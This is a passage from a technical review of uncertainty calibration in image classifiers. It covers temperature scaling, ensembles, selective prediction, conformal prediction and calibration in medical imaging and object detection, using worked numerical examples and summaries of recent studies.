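Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six ImageNet classifiers on 19 types of corruption at five strengths. For the three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, accuracy fell with each step, but ECE fell too, so calibration appeared to improve. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, the newer collection of ordinary photographs, where their ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet. For the three older designs, it was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

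Blur can bring an underconfident network's confidence closer to its accuracy, because it can lower accuracy more than confidence. Suppose a network is right on 86% of clean images with an average confidence of 77%, so it is underconfident by nine points. Blur lowers its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 69%, which leaves a gap of only one point. If a developer had first raised its clean confidence to 86%, and blur had then lowered it by the same eight points, to 78%, the network would be overconfident by eight points on the blurred images. A stronger blur could make the uncorrected network overconfident too.

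Hekler and colleagues observed this reversal in EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth and highest. Corrections fitted on ImageNet worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. They improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. The older ResNet and Vision Transformer still benefited on both sets.

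These results don't justify leaving a newer network uncorrected. After correction, the newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shifts. More flexible corrections, such as isotonic regression and splines, lost most of their advantage over temperature scaling as the corruption got stronger.

The unusual pattern also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted those photographs. ECE rose along with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues attribute the ImageNet pattern to the networks' training, especially the extensive pretraining on photographs similar to ImageNet's, rather than to their designs.

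### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Artificial blur may be a poor substitute for a new hospital. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks whose test images differ for ordinary reasons:

| Task | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and objects (two tasks) | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
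| Wild animals | Automatic cameras at some locations | Cameras at other locations |
| 345 everyday classes | Photographs | Clip art, sketches, paintings and other drawings |
| Breast density | One mammography machine | Other machines and image types |
| Chest X-rays | One hospital's collection | Another hospital's collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | One large collection | Collections from other countries |
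| Tumour tissue | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |

They used six network designs trained from scratch and four or five pretrained ones, with several training losses and ten kinds of recalibration. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the classes. Their results therefore describe the networks that a developer who selects by accuracy would release.

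Networks that started from foundation models such as CLIP were clearly better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images, regardless of the recalibration method applied afterward. Roschewitz and colleagues also compared a pretrained Vision Transformer with one of the same size trained from scratch, and the pretrained one was better calibrated, so size does not explain the difference.

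For networks trained from scratch and not recalibrated afterwards, combining label smoothing with a penalty on low-entropy predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. Neither technique was as consistent alone. After recalibration, no special training loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy.

### Unrelated images in the calibration set

For a single network, the most effective correction was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out images before fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues used about a tenth as many textures as held-out images and gave each texture a label that divides the probability equally among all classes. This improved calibration under shift for both photographs and medical scans.

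Suppose a two-class network's larger logit always exceeds the other by 4, and the network is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out images. Fitting the temperature on those images gives a temperature of 1.82 and a confidence of 90%. Adding 100 textures with the same logit gap, each labelled 50% for each class, lowers the best-fitting confidence to $(900 + 50)/1{,}100$, or 86%, and raises the temperature to 2.17. If accuracy drops to 80% at a new hospital while the gap stays the same, the network is overconfident by 6 points instead of 10, but it is now underconfident by 4 points on familiar images.

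In this example, the textures contain no information about the new hospital. They lower confidence on all images, by an amount that depends partly on how many textures the developer adds. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice on several tasks, where methods that improved calibration under shift made it worse on familiar images, sometimes substantially. They chose one tenth after comparing results on familiar and shifted test sets. A developer with a new task cannot make that comparison in advance, and may gain somewhat less.

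More elaborate corrections for shift were not clearly better. Energy-based calibration, which sets a separate temperature for each image and normally uses texture images, had no significant advantage over plain temperature scaling when both used the same textures. Another method adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's internal features are from those of familiar images. It helped considerably on mammograms, but it made results worse in some tests on tumour tissue and had little effect on many other tasks.

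### Correcting an ensemble before or after averaging

Roschewitz and colleagues formed ensembles by picking three of their trained models at random. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members with every correction the researchers tried, and the ensembles of pretrained models were the best calibrated.

The order of correction and averaging mattered. On familiar images, Rahaman and Thiery's results favoured averaging first, and Roschewitz and colleagues found the same on most tasks. On shifted images, correcting each member first was consistently better.

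Both results follow if averaging lowers confidence. Suppose an ensemble whose members were corrected before averaging is underconfident by ten points on familiar images. On images from a new scanner, its accuracy falls by ten points more than its confidence, so it becomes calibrated on average. If the developer had corrected the ensemble after averaging instead, it would have started with no gap and become overconfident by about ten points.

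This may also be why texture images often made ensembles worse. The textures lower the confidence of members whose average is already conservative. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each ensemble member, without textures.

### Recalibrating for a new hospital

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, describe a correction that did not transfer. They trained two networks on CheXpert chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, then tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a different hospital system. The temperatures fitted on CheXpert were between 0.75 and 0.82, which raises confidence. On MIMIC-CXR, these temperatures changed ECE by no more than 0.006 in any of the four combinations of network and condition, but they raised average confidence on wrong answers in all four, in one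 case from 72% to 76%.

A temperature below 1 raises confidence on right and wrong answers alike, so the rise on wrong answers is weaker evidence than it appears. The Brier score, a fairer test, stayed the same in one case and got slightly worse in the other three, so the correction brought no benefit. Part of the problem may be the small held-out set. Zhang and colleagues fitted the temperatures on 202 X-rays that they had already used to choose the checkpoints.

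A developer with unlabelled images from the new hospital can try to use them in calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) compares several methods designed for shifted images. One of them, TransCal, uses importance weighting, which gives more influence to held-out images that resemble the new ones. This can help the clinic with two cameras if its held-out set contains some photographs from the new camera, but not if none of the held-out photographs look similar to the new ones.

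The paper also includes an "oracle" that recalibrates with labels for the new images. Outside a benchmark, someone can often label a sample from the new source. Ovadia and colleagues point out that with enough of these labels, a developer can measure the gap directly and correct it without assuming anything about how the images have changed.

### Which conclusions of 2019 survive

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that uncertainty estimates get worse as a shift grows, whatever the method, and this is still the usual outcome. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on four satellite and aerial datasets, training only a linear classifier on top of each. Artificial cloud at the third of five severity levels lowered average accuracy from 84% to 34%, and all but one encoder then had an ECE above 0.2. Almost all the calibration error was overconfidence.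 Networks that start out underconfident are the main exception, because their ECE can fall before it rises.

The warning about temperature scaling has held up best. For the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images, temperature scaling barely changed the average ECE under that cloud, which was 0.400 before and 0.403 after. Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Like the texture images, the Gaussian process reduced overconfidence under shift but worsened calibration on familiar images.

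Researchers disagree about a third conclusion from 2019, that good calibration on familiar images does little to predict calibration under shift. Minderer and colleagues found that the model families with the best calibration on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted sets. Lehmann and colleagues found almost no relation between the ECE rankings of 16 satellite encoders on clean and cloudy images, with a Kendall's τ of 0.07 (1 means two rankings agree completely, and about 0 means they are unrelated). The two findings can both be right. The satellite encoders had nearly equal ECE on clean images, so their order there may have been largely chance, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared families with clear differences. With only 16 encoders, τ is also imprecise. A large calibration advantage on familiar images may therefore carry over to shifted ones, but an ECE difference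 of a point or less is a poor basis for choosing a network.

Pretraining, which the 2019 benchmark did not study, is now a good first step, though its benefit depends on the model. Under the same cloud, encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images had an average ECE of 0.400, compared with 0.241 for those pretrained on general photographs. The two groups also differed in design and size, so the pretraining images may not be the cause of this gap.

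The recommendation to use ensembles also still holds, and the evidence is stronger now that Roschewitz and colleagues have confirmed it on natural shifts. Lehmann and colleagues saw only partial gains, and for one encoder an ensemble raised ECE by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. But their five members were linear classifiers on the same frozen features, so their predictions could differ only a little. The advice on recalibration has changed most since 2019. A developer who expects mostly familiar images should fit one temperature after averaging the members' predictions, while one who expects a new scanner or region should recalibrate each member before averaging.

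## Do uncertainty scores pick out the wrong predictions?

A clinic that refers doubtful images to a doctor needs wrong predictions to have lower confidence scores than right ones. Calibration does not guarantee this. On many classifiers, softmax confidence ranks errors about as well as more elaborate scores do. Networks trained with label smoothing are an exception, because label smoothing can damage the ranking so badly that a strict error limit leaves almost no images for the network to label.

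### Ten images in order of confidence

In selective prediction, the system keeps a prediction if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise refers the image to somebody else. Coverage is the share of predictions it keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

Suppose a network labels ten images, seven of them correctly. The table lists the images in order of confidence and shows what happens each time the clinic lowers the threshold enough to keep one more.

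| Images kept | Confidence of the latest image | Its label | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | Wrong | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | Right | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.81 | Right | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | Right | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.66 | Wrong | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.58 | Right | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.45 | Wrong | 3 | 30% |

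If the clinic can accept a 15% error rate, it should set the threshold at 0.74 and keep seven predictions. A stricter threshold of 0.90 would give a higher error rate, 25%, because one of the four predictions above it is wrong.

The area under the curve is the average of the last column, 0.153. A score that put all three errors at the bottom would have an area of 0.065, and a random order would average 0.30.

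This area gives a lot of weight to a few confident errors. If the wrong image in fourth place moved to first place, the area would rise to 0.337, worse than random. The scores would still carry some information, because the right prediction would have the higher confidence in 13 of the 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. That is an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.76 for the original order and 0.5 for a random one.

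Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the errors by all images instead of only those kept. For accuracy $a$, the area under this new curve is

$$(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The formula gives 0.095 for the original order, 0.125 after moving the error to the top, and 0.15 for a random order. Lower is better, so the altered score is still better than chance by this measure.

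When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching to their measure changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the older measure gave a better result to a method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking, because four of the other method's 446 errors were very confident. The most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so label noise can also influence the older measure.

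### Calibration and ranking

A correction that preserves the order of the confidences cannot improve selective prediction, because the clinic would keep the same images at every coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) adds that histogram binning can make selective prediction worse. It gives every image in a bin the same confidence, so the choice among those images becomes random.

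With two classes, temperature scaling always preserves the order. If the larger logit leads by $\Delta$, the confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

At any fixed $T$, a larger lead gives a higher confidence, so images stay in the order of their leads.

With three or more classes, confidence also depends on how many other classes have logits close to the highest one. Suppose one image has logits of 10, 8 and 0, and another has logits of 10, 7.5 and 7.5. At temperature $T=1$, the first image has the higher confidence, 88.1% against 85.9%. At $T=0.5$, the second does, 98.7% against 98.2%. Lowering the temperature makes confidence depend more on the gap between the top two logits and less on how many others are close behind. Neither ranking is better in general, so developers need labelled images to check which one puts more errors among the least confident predictions.

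### Which ImageNet classifiers rank their errors well?

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, mainly using softmax confidence as the score. One Vision Transformer was right on 99% of images when it kept only the 47% it was most confident about (47% coverage), and on 95% at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL reached neither accuracy at any coverage. A smaller Vision Transformer stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%, although its overall accuracy was lower than EfficientNet-V2-XL's. A developer who chose between those two by overall accuracy would have picked the one less useful for referral under a strict error limit.

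On average, better-calibrated models were somewhat better at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones. The correlation between AUROC and ECE was −0.44 across all models, but it varied by architecture. It was −0.74 among 33 ResNets and +0.76 among 28 XCiT transformers, so worse-calibrated XCiT models tended to rank errors better. Accuracy was an equally unreliable guide, since larger and more accurate models ranked errors better in some families and worse in others.

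Temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of the 523 models, mainly those with a fitted temperature below 1. Models with a temperature above 1 more often got worse. This may be why Rabanser and Papernot found that scaling improved the calibration of three CIFAR-100 networks of different sizes but barely changed their selective prediction. Ensembles of five networks improved selective prediction most, though part of that gain may come from their higher accuracy, which also affects the measure used.

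Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, looked for a better score that needs only the logits. The best of more than 20 methods subtracts the mean logit $\bar{z}$, divides by the overall size of the logits and takes the largest result:

$$\text{score} = \max_k \frac{z_k - \bar{z}}{\bigl(\sum_j |z_j - \bar{z}|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}$$

A developer picks $p$ by testing several values on labelled images, and fewer than 500 images were enough for ImageNet. The score is not a probability, but with it EfficientNet-V2-XL can keep 55% of images at a 2% error rate. No threshold on its softmax confidence could achieve that. This or a similar correction clearly helped 58 of 84 classifiers. For the other 26, including the older network VGG16, softmax confidence was already as good as any alternative.

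With the corrected score, accuracy almost completely determined the area under the risk-coverage curve. Part of this relationship is guaranteed, because the curve ends at the overall error rate. But more accurate classifiers tended to do better even on a normalised version, which compares each classifier with a perfect and a random ordering of its own errors. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to selective prediction after the developer has corrected the score, but a poor one before that.

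The correction also helped on corrupted images. A ResNet-50 classified 81% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 59% after moderate corruption. To get back to 81% accuracy on the images it kept, the system could keep 52% of the corrupted images using softmax confidence and 59% using the corrected score.

### How label smoothing damages the ranking

Besides lowering confidence, label smoothing can make uncertainty scores worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet and varied only the amount of smoothing. Some smoothed networks were slightly more accurate when they labelled every image. But to keep the error rate within 1% by rejecting the least certain predictions, all of them had to reject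 almost every image.

The cause lies in how smoothing changes the training signal for the largest logit. Let $\alpha$ be the amount of smoothing, $K$ the number of classes and $q$ the true chance that the predicted class is right. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, smoothing pushes the largest logit down by an extra amount proportional to

$$\alpha\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, this is 0.095 for a prediction that is 95% likely to be right and 0.050 for one that is 50% likely. Training therefore lowers confidence more for predictions that are likely to be right than for doubtful ones, and some errors end up with higher confidence than correct answers.

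The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, then kept the tenth of the images on which each network was most confident. The ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 168 of its 9,088 images. The network with the strongest smoothing misclassified 905, most of them sketches.

Cattelan and Silva's score repaired most of this damage. Among the smoothed network's predictions with equal softmax confidence, the wrong ones tended to have a higher maximum logit, and the corrected score ranks such predictions lower. The ordinary network's correct and wrong predictions didn't differ in this way, so the correction hardly changed its results. Many of the public classifiers with poor rankings were trained with label smoothing, so it is a likely cause there too. But their training recipes also differ in other ways,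 and Cattelan and Silva suspect that mixup, which also softens labels, worsens rankings similarly.

### Softmax confidence against specialised scores

Researchers have proposed many replacements for softmax confidence, but have often tested them only against others from the same line of research. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four such lines on familiar images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and new classes. They included softmax confidence both in its plain form and averaged over dropout passes, and none of the specialised methods consistently beat it.

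ConfidNet adds a part to the network that estimates the probability of the true class, and its results depended heavily on the dataset. On images of tumour tissue, it halved the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, from 0.010 to 0.005. On photographs from wildlife cameras, it more than doubled the area, from 0.062 to 0.143. Methods for detecting unfamiliar images did best when the new images were very different from the training set, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. They lost that advantage on subtler changes.

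Softmax's poor reputation is partly due to rounding. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds confidences very close to 1 up to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. This affected 82% of a Vision Transformer's CIFAR-10 predictions and lowered AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86. Computing softmax with 64-bit numbers restored most of the ranking.

The benchmark included no deep ensembles and used the older area under the curve. Traub and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the benchmark, later showed that the choice of metric affects which scores rank highest. The evidence therefore supports using softmax confidence as the baseline that a new score has to beat on several datasets, but it doesn't show that softmax confidence is the best score available.

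The evidence on dropout is mixed. Jaeger and colleagues found that averaging over dropout passes often helped, partly because dropout made their networks more accurate. Galil and colleagues added dropout passes to existing ImageNet classifiers and used entropy as the score, which consistently ranked predictions worse than softmax confidence did.

Rabanser and Papernot suggest a way to check whether a better ranking is possible. A developer trains a second model on the network's internal features to predict which of the network's labels are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the network's confidence does, the confidence is missing information that another score could use.

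### One threshold for different groups

A threshold that works well overall may refer far more images from one group than from another. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three image-text models on photographs of land birds and water birds, some with the wrong kind of background. They used the gap between the two logits as the score, which with two classes gives the same ranking as softmax confidence, and set the threshold to keep about 80% of images. Coverage, the share of images kept, was 13 to 22 percentage points lower for the worst-served group than overall. Swapping the backgrounds behind the same birds changed the gap, so the score depended partly on the background.

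Using the largest logit itself as the score narrowed the gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the error among the images kept by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. No score was best on both datasets, so developers need to measure coverage and error for each group that matters to them.

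### Passing doubtful images to a larger model

In a cascade, a larger model takes the place of the human reviewer. A small network labels every image first, and the system sends only some of them to the larger model. If the larger model needs ten times as much computation per image and receives 30% of the images, the cascade uses on average 4 times the small network's computation per image, compared with 10 times if the larger model labeled every image by itself.

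A small model's low confidence alone does not justify sending an image to a larger model, because the larger model's confidence may be just as low if the image is ambiguous. Hao and colleagues therefore group validation images by the small model's confidence and compare the two models' average confidence in each group. The small model handles the groups in which the larger model's confidence advantage is smallest.

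They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the models the cascade closed, averaged over every possible share of images sent to the stronger model. Sending images at random would score 0.5, and their cascade scored 0.80 on ImageNet. Under the heaviest corruption, the score fell to 0.64 for noise, 0.60 for motion blur and 0.54 for fog. The cascade was thus little better than random in fog, when users would most want doubtful images to reach the stronger model.

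Temperature scaling made almost no difference on ImageNet, because the small model was already well calibrated. Calibration helped more with language models.

Hao and colleagues also report that two mid-sized image models, each about 82% accurate, reached up to 90% together. To reach 90%, the second model would have to correct at least 44% of the first one's errors, even if it never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This gain is surprisingly large for a rule based on confidence alone and needs replication.

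### Sets of labels with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction deals with doubt by returning several labels. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier. For a 90% target:

1. Set aside 999 labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. Give each one a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to its true class.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. In general, with $n$ images and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
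4. For a new image, output every class for which 1 minus its probability is no greater than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 15%. The photograph with 65% for cat, 24% for dog and 3% for deer gets the set "cat or dog", and a clearer one with 97% for cat gets only "cat".

The set is guaranteed to contain the true class with at least 90% probability if the new image and the 999 others are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Images drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. The new image's true-class score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, and at least 900 of those ranks are within the threshold.

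This argument does not require calibrated probabilities. The guarantee also holds for a poor network, but its sets may contain too many labels to be useful. The 90% is also an average over possible draws of the 999 images. For a single draw, the long-run hit rate typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point.

An average of 90% doesn't guarantee 90% for any single image or group. If a clinic takes half its photographs with each of two cameras, the prediction sets could contain the true label 98% of the time for one camera and 82% for the other. A separate threshold for each camera restores the guarantee within both groups, but requires labelled images from each. With 99 labelled images per camera, each threshold is that camera's 90th smallest score.

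The guarantee can also fail for images that the clinic selects afterwards. Suppose half the sets contain a single label and 88% of those are right, while 92% of the larger sets include the true class. The average is 90%, but a clinic that acts only on single labels will be right 88% of the time. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses this by fitting two settings together, one that controls which images to accept and one that controls how large their sets are. The aim is to keep the risk among accepted images within a chosen limit while keeping the sets small.

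Distribution shift breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. If images from a new scanner push the true-class score above the threshold 25% of the time, the hit rate is 75%, whatever the original target was. Sahoo and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sharma and Dutta that documents such failures for particular classes. In images, this may happen when a network is overconfident, as the satellite networks were under artificial cloud. If a wrong class gets most of the probability, the true class easily drops out of the set.

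A developer can compute a new threshold from labelled images from the new source. Even 99 images restore the 90% guarantee on average, although the hit rate for any particular set of 99 would typically differ from 90% by about three points.

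## Do the findings hold for medical images, object detection, segmentation and 3D reconstruction?

Most of the experiments so far used everyday photographs with one label each. Accuracy is just as poor a guide to whether a model's confidence is reliable on medical images, and in tasks where the model draws boxes, outlines tumours or estimates distances. Simple recalibration usually helps here too, but it mainly corrects the average and can leave confidence wrong for individual patients or scenes. These tasks also raise the new question of what 80% confidence means when an answer can be partly right.

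### Three eye diseases

For *Beyond Accuracy: Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification in Retinal Disease Screening*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) compiled more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets. The photographs cover age-related macular degeneration, glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy, three major causes of vision loss. For each disease, a model labels a photograph "healthy" or "diseased".

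The benchmark compares three models, each a frozen pretrained network with a trained linear classifier on top. Two use Vision Transformers pretrained on everyday photographs, one with a classifier trained using cross-entropy and the other using focal loss. The third, RETFound-Green, has the same design but was pretrained on retinal photographs.

| Disease | Photographs showing it | AUROC, cross-entropy | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, RETFound-Green | ECE, focal loss |
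|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | about 4% | 0.911 | 0.257 | 0.276 | 0.350 |
| Glaucoma | about 6% | 0.908 | 0.171 | 0.127 | 0.277 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | about 29% | 0.792 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.165 |

For macular degeneration, the focal-loss model had an AUROC of 0.912 and the cross-entropy model had 0.911, but the focal-loss model's ECE was 9 points higher. A developer who compared only their AUROCs would have missed this difference in calibration. All three models were worst at separating healthy from diseased eyes for diabetic retinopathy, but they were best calibrated on that disease.

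The researchers also tried test-time augmentation, which averages a model's predictions over 20 randomly altered copies of each photograph. For macular degeneration, this cut RETFound-Green's ECE from 0.276 to 0.173 and its Brier score from 0.172 to 0.118, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.883 to 0.810. The probabilities were closer to the truth on average but separated diseased eyes from healthy ones less well. For the cross-entropy model, augmentation improved both calibration and AUROC on glaucoma, with ECE falling from 0.171 to 0.059. On diabetic retinopathy, it raised AUROC slightly but worsened calibration.

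Ensembles and dropout had little effect on calibration, changing ECE by at most 0.017 across the nine combinations of model and disease. The five ensemble members shared one frozen network and differed only in their final classifiers, so the result is weak evidence against ensembles of fully separate networks.

How the researchers computed an uncertainty score from the ensemble mattered more. In all nine combinations, selective prediction was worse when they ranked photographs by disagreement between the members' probabilities than when they used one model's softmax confidence. Ranking by the entropy of the averaged prediction gave results close to those of softmax confidence. For the cross-entropy model on glaucoma, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.106 with disagreement and 0.078 with either of the other two scores.

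Test-time augmentation gave the largest gains in selective prediction, but not for every disease. With errors limited to 5%, the cross-entropy model could keep its predictions for only 4.7% of the macular degeneration photographs using softmax confidence, but 57.3% using augmentation. For diabetic retinopathy, no method could keep more than 6%, so a clinic with that limit would have to send nearly every photograph to a doctor.

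Conformal prediction came close to its 90% target in every case, with sets that contained the true label for 86% to 95% of photographs, even for the badly calibrated focal-loss model. However, there were only two labels, and a set that contains both is always right but gives the doctor no information. Jebeli and colleagues did not systematically examine set sizes, so these rates alone do not show that the sets would be useful in a clinic.

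The benchmark also has fewer test photographs than its headline total, because most of the photographs are for training. The official test sets for glaucoma contain fewer than 900 photographs, and a fifth of the test photographs were used to fit the conformal thresholds. Small differences between methods on glaucoma may be due to chance, but the gaps in ECE between the diseases are far too large to be.

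### Did class weights cause the miscalibration?

The training loss is a likely cause, because Jebeli and colleagues weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency. If 4% of the training photographs show the disease, each of them counts 24 times as much as a healthy one. By the formula given earlier for weighted cross-entropy, a photograph with a 10% chance of disease gets an output of 73%. One with a 1% chance gets 20%, so the model classifies it as healthy with 80% confidence when the confidence should be 99%. The weights don't change the order of the photographs, so AUROC can stay high.

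The pattern across diseases fits this explanation. Rarer diseases had larger weights, and in all three models they also had higher ECE. This is only suggestive because there are just three diseases and they differ in other ways. The test photographs also come from only a few of the 32 datasets, so distribution shift may have contributed. Jebeli and colleagues did not test whether the weights were the cause, and all their models used them. Training the same classifiers without weights would settle the question with little extra work.

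Focal loss made calibration worse for every disease. Its benefit on everyday photographs seems to come from offsetting overfitting, but a linear classifier on frozen features overfits much less than a whole network, so there may have been little to offset. For macular degeneration, the focal-loss model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 0.569, the same as if it had given the true class a probability of 57% every time, which is very cautious for a model with an AUROC of 0.912.

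If the weights are to blame, temperature scaling is the wrong repair. In terms of logits, a weight of 24 adds a constant, $\ln 24 \approx 3.2$, to the lead of "diseased" over "healthy". Temperature scaling can only multiply or divide that lead, so it can never move a probability from one side of 50% to the other. The photograph with a 10% chance of disease would stay above 50% at every temperature. Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, can correct it because it fits an offset as well as a multiplier:

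$$q' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score, and the developer fits $a$ and $b$ on held-out labelled images. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = -3.2$ would undo the weights exactly.

### Other medical images and groups of patients

Hekler and colleagues took four networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all their layers on each of four biomedical datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, about 5,600 chest X-rays of children, about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and about 109,000 cross-sectional scans of the retina. On every dataset, the two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers (ViT and BEiT).

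On ImageNet, ViT was much better calibrated than ConvNeXt before correction, so the ranking from everyday photographs did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit medical images because they detect small local patterns such as edges and textures. This explanation is plausible but untested. With two networks of each kind, other differences between them could explain the result.

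Recalibration was also less reliable. It worked about as well on skin lesions as on everyday photographs, but it helped less on the other three datasets. Temperature scaling was among the most dependable methods. Isotonic regression and splines had done better on ImageNet but lost their advantage here. Flexible corrections need many held-out images, which could explain the result for breast ultrasound but not for the large retinal dataset.

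None of these averages shows whether a model is calibrated for particular groups of patients, such as those defined by age, sex or ethnicity. Jebeli and colleagues say they did not systematically evaluate coverage within subgroups. Calibration by age could matter a lot for macular degeneration, which becomes more common as people get older. Suppose a model's probabilities are right for a population in which 4% have the disease, and a clinic uses it for older patients, of whom 12% do. If diseased and healthy eyes each look the same at every age, the odds of disease for every photograph are 3.3 times what the model's output implies, so an output of 20% should be 45%. The model would underestimate the risk for the patients most likely to be ill, even though its AUROC among them could be as high as in the original population.

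### Object detection

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence. A box can have the right class but be partly off the object, so testers also check how well it overlaps the true box. They usually measure this with intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A box typically counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5.

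*Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes detection ECE (D-ECE), an adaptation of ECE for object detection. D-ECE groups boxes instead of images by confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with its precision, the share of boxes that are correct. Some researchers also group boxes by size and position to find out whether a detector is less reliable for small objects or near the edge of the picture.

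D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the overlap threshold the same as a perfect one, while location-aware ECE also accounts for how well the box fits. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses a version for 3D object detection that replaces precision with the average fit score, counting false detections as zero. Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them are correct, with an average IoU of 0.75. D-ECE is zero because 80% of the boxes are correct, which matches the confidence. If IoU is the fit score, the average over all 100 boxes is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, so the location-aware error is 20 points. Both results are valid because the metrics test different claims about the box.

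The overlap rule becomes unreliable for tiny objects. If a predicted box of 40 by 40 pixels is one pixel too far right and one too low, its IoU is 0.91. The same shift gives a box of 4 by 4 pixels an IoU of 0.39, so the detection counts as wrong. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) identifies this problem in infrared drone images of people and proposes training the confidence against a measure of fit that does not depend on size.

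A bigger gap in D-ECE is that it ignores missed objects. Lane points out that an object the detector fails to find has no confidence score, so it cannot enter the calculation. Suppose a street scene contains 100 pedestrians, and a detector draws only ten boxes, all correct and all with 99% confidence. Its D-ECE is 0.01, although it has missed 90 people.

Developers create this problem when they choose which boxes to keep. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, studied DETR, a type of detector that outputs hundreds of boxes for every image. In training, each real object is paired with one box, and the model learns to label all the others "background". These spare boxes often fit an object well, but their confidence is close to zero. Low confidence can therefore mean either that the object is ambiguous or that the box is a spare for an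 obvious object.

The researchers varied the confidence threshold above which the detector keeps a box. D-ECE was lowest with a threshold close to 1, which discards almost every detection. Average precision, the standard measure of detection accuracy, was best with a threshold close to 0, which keeps all the extra boxes. A developer who tuned the threshold by either measure would get an unusable detector.

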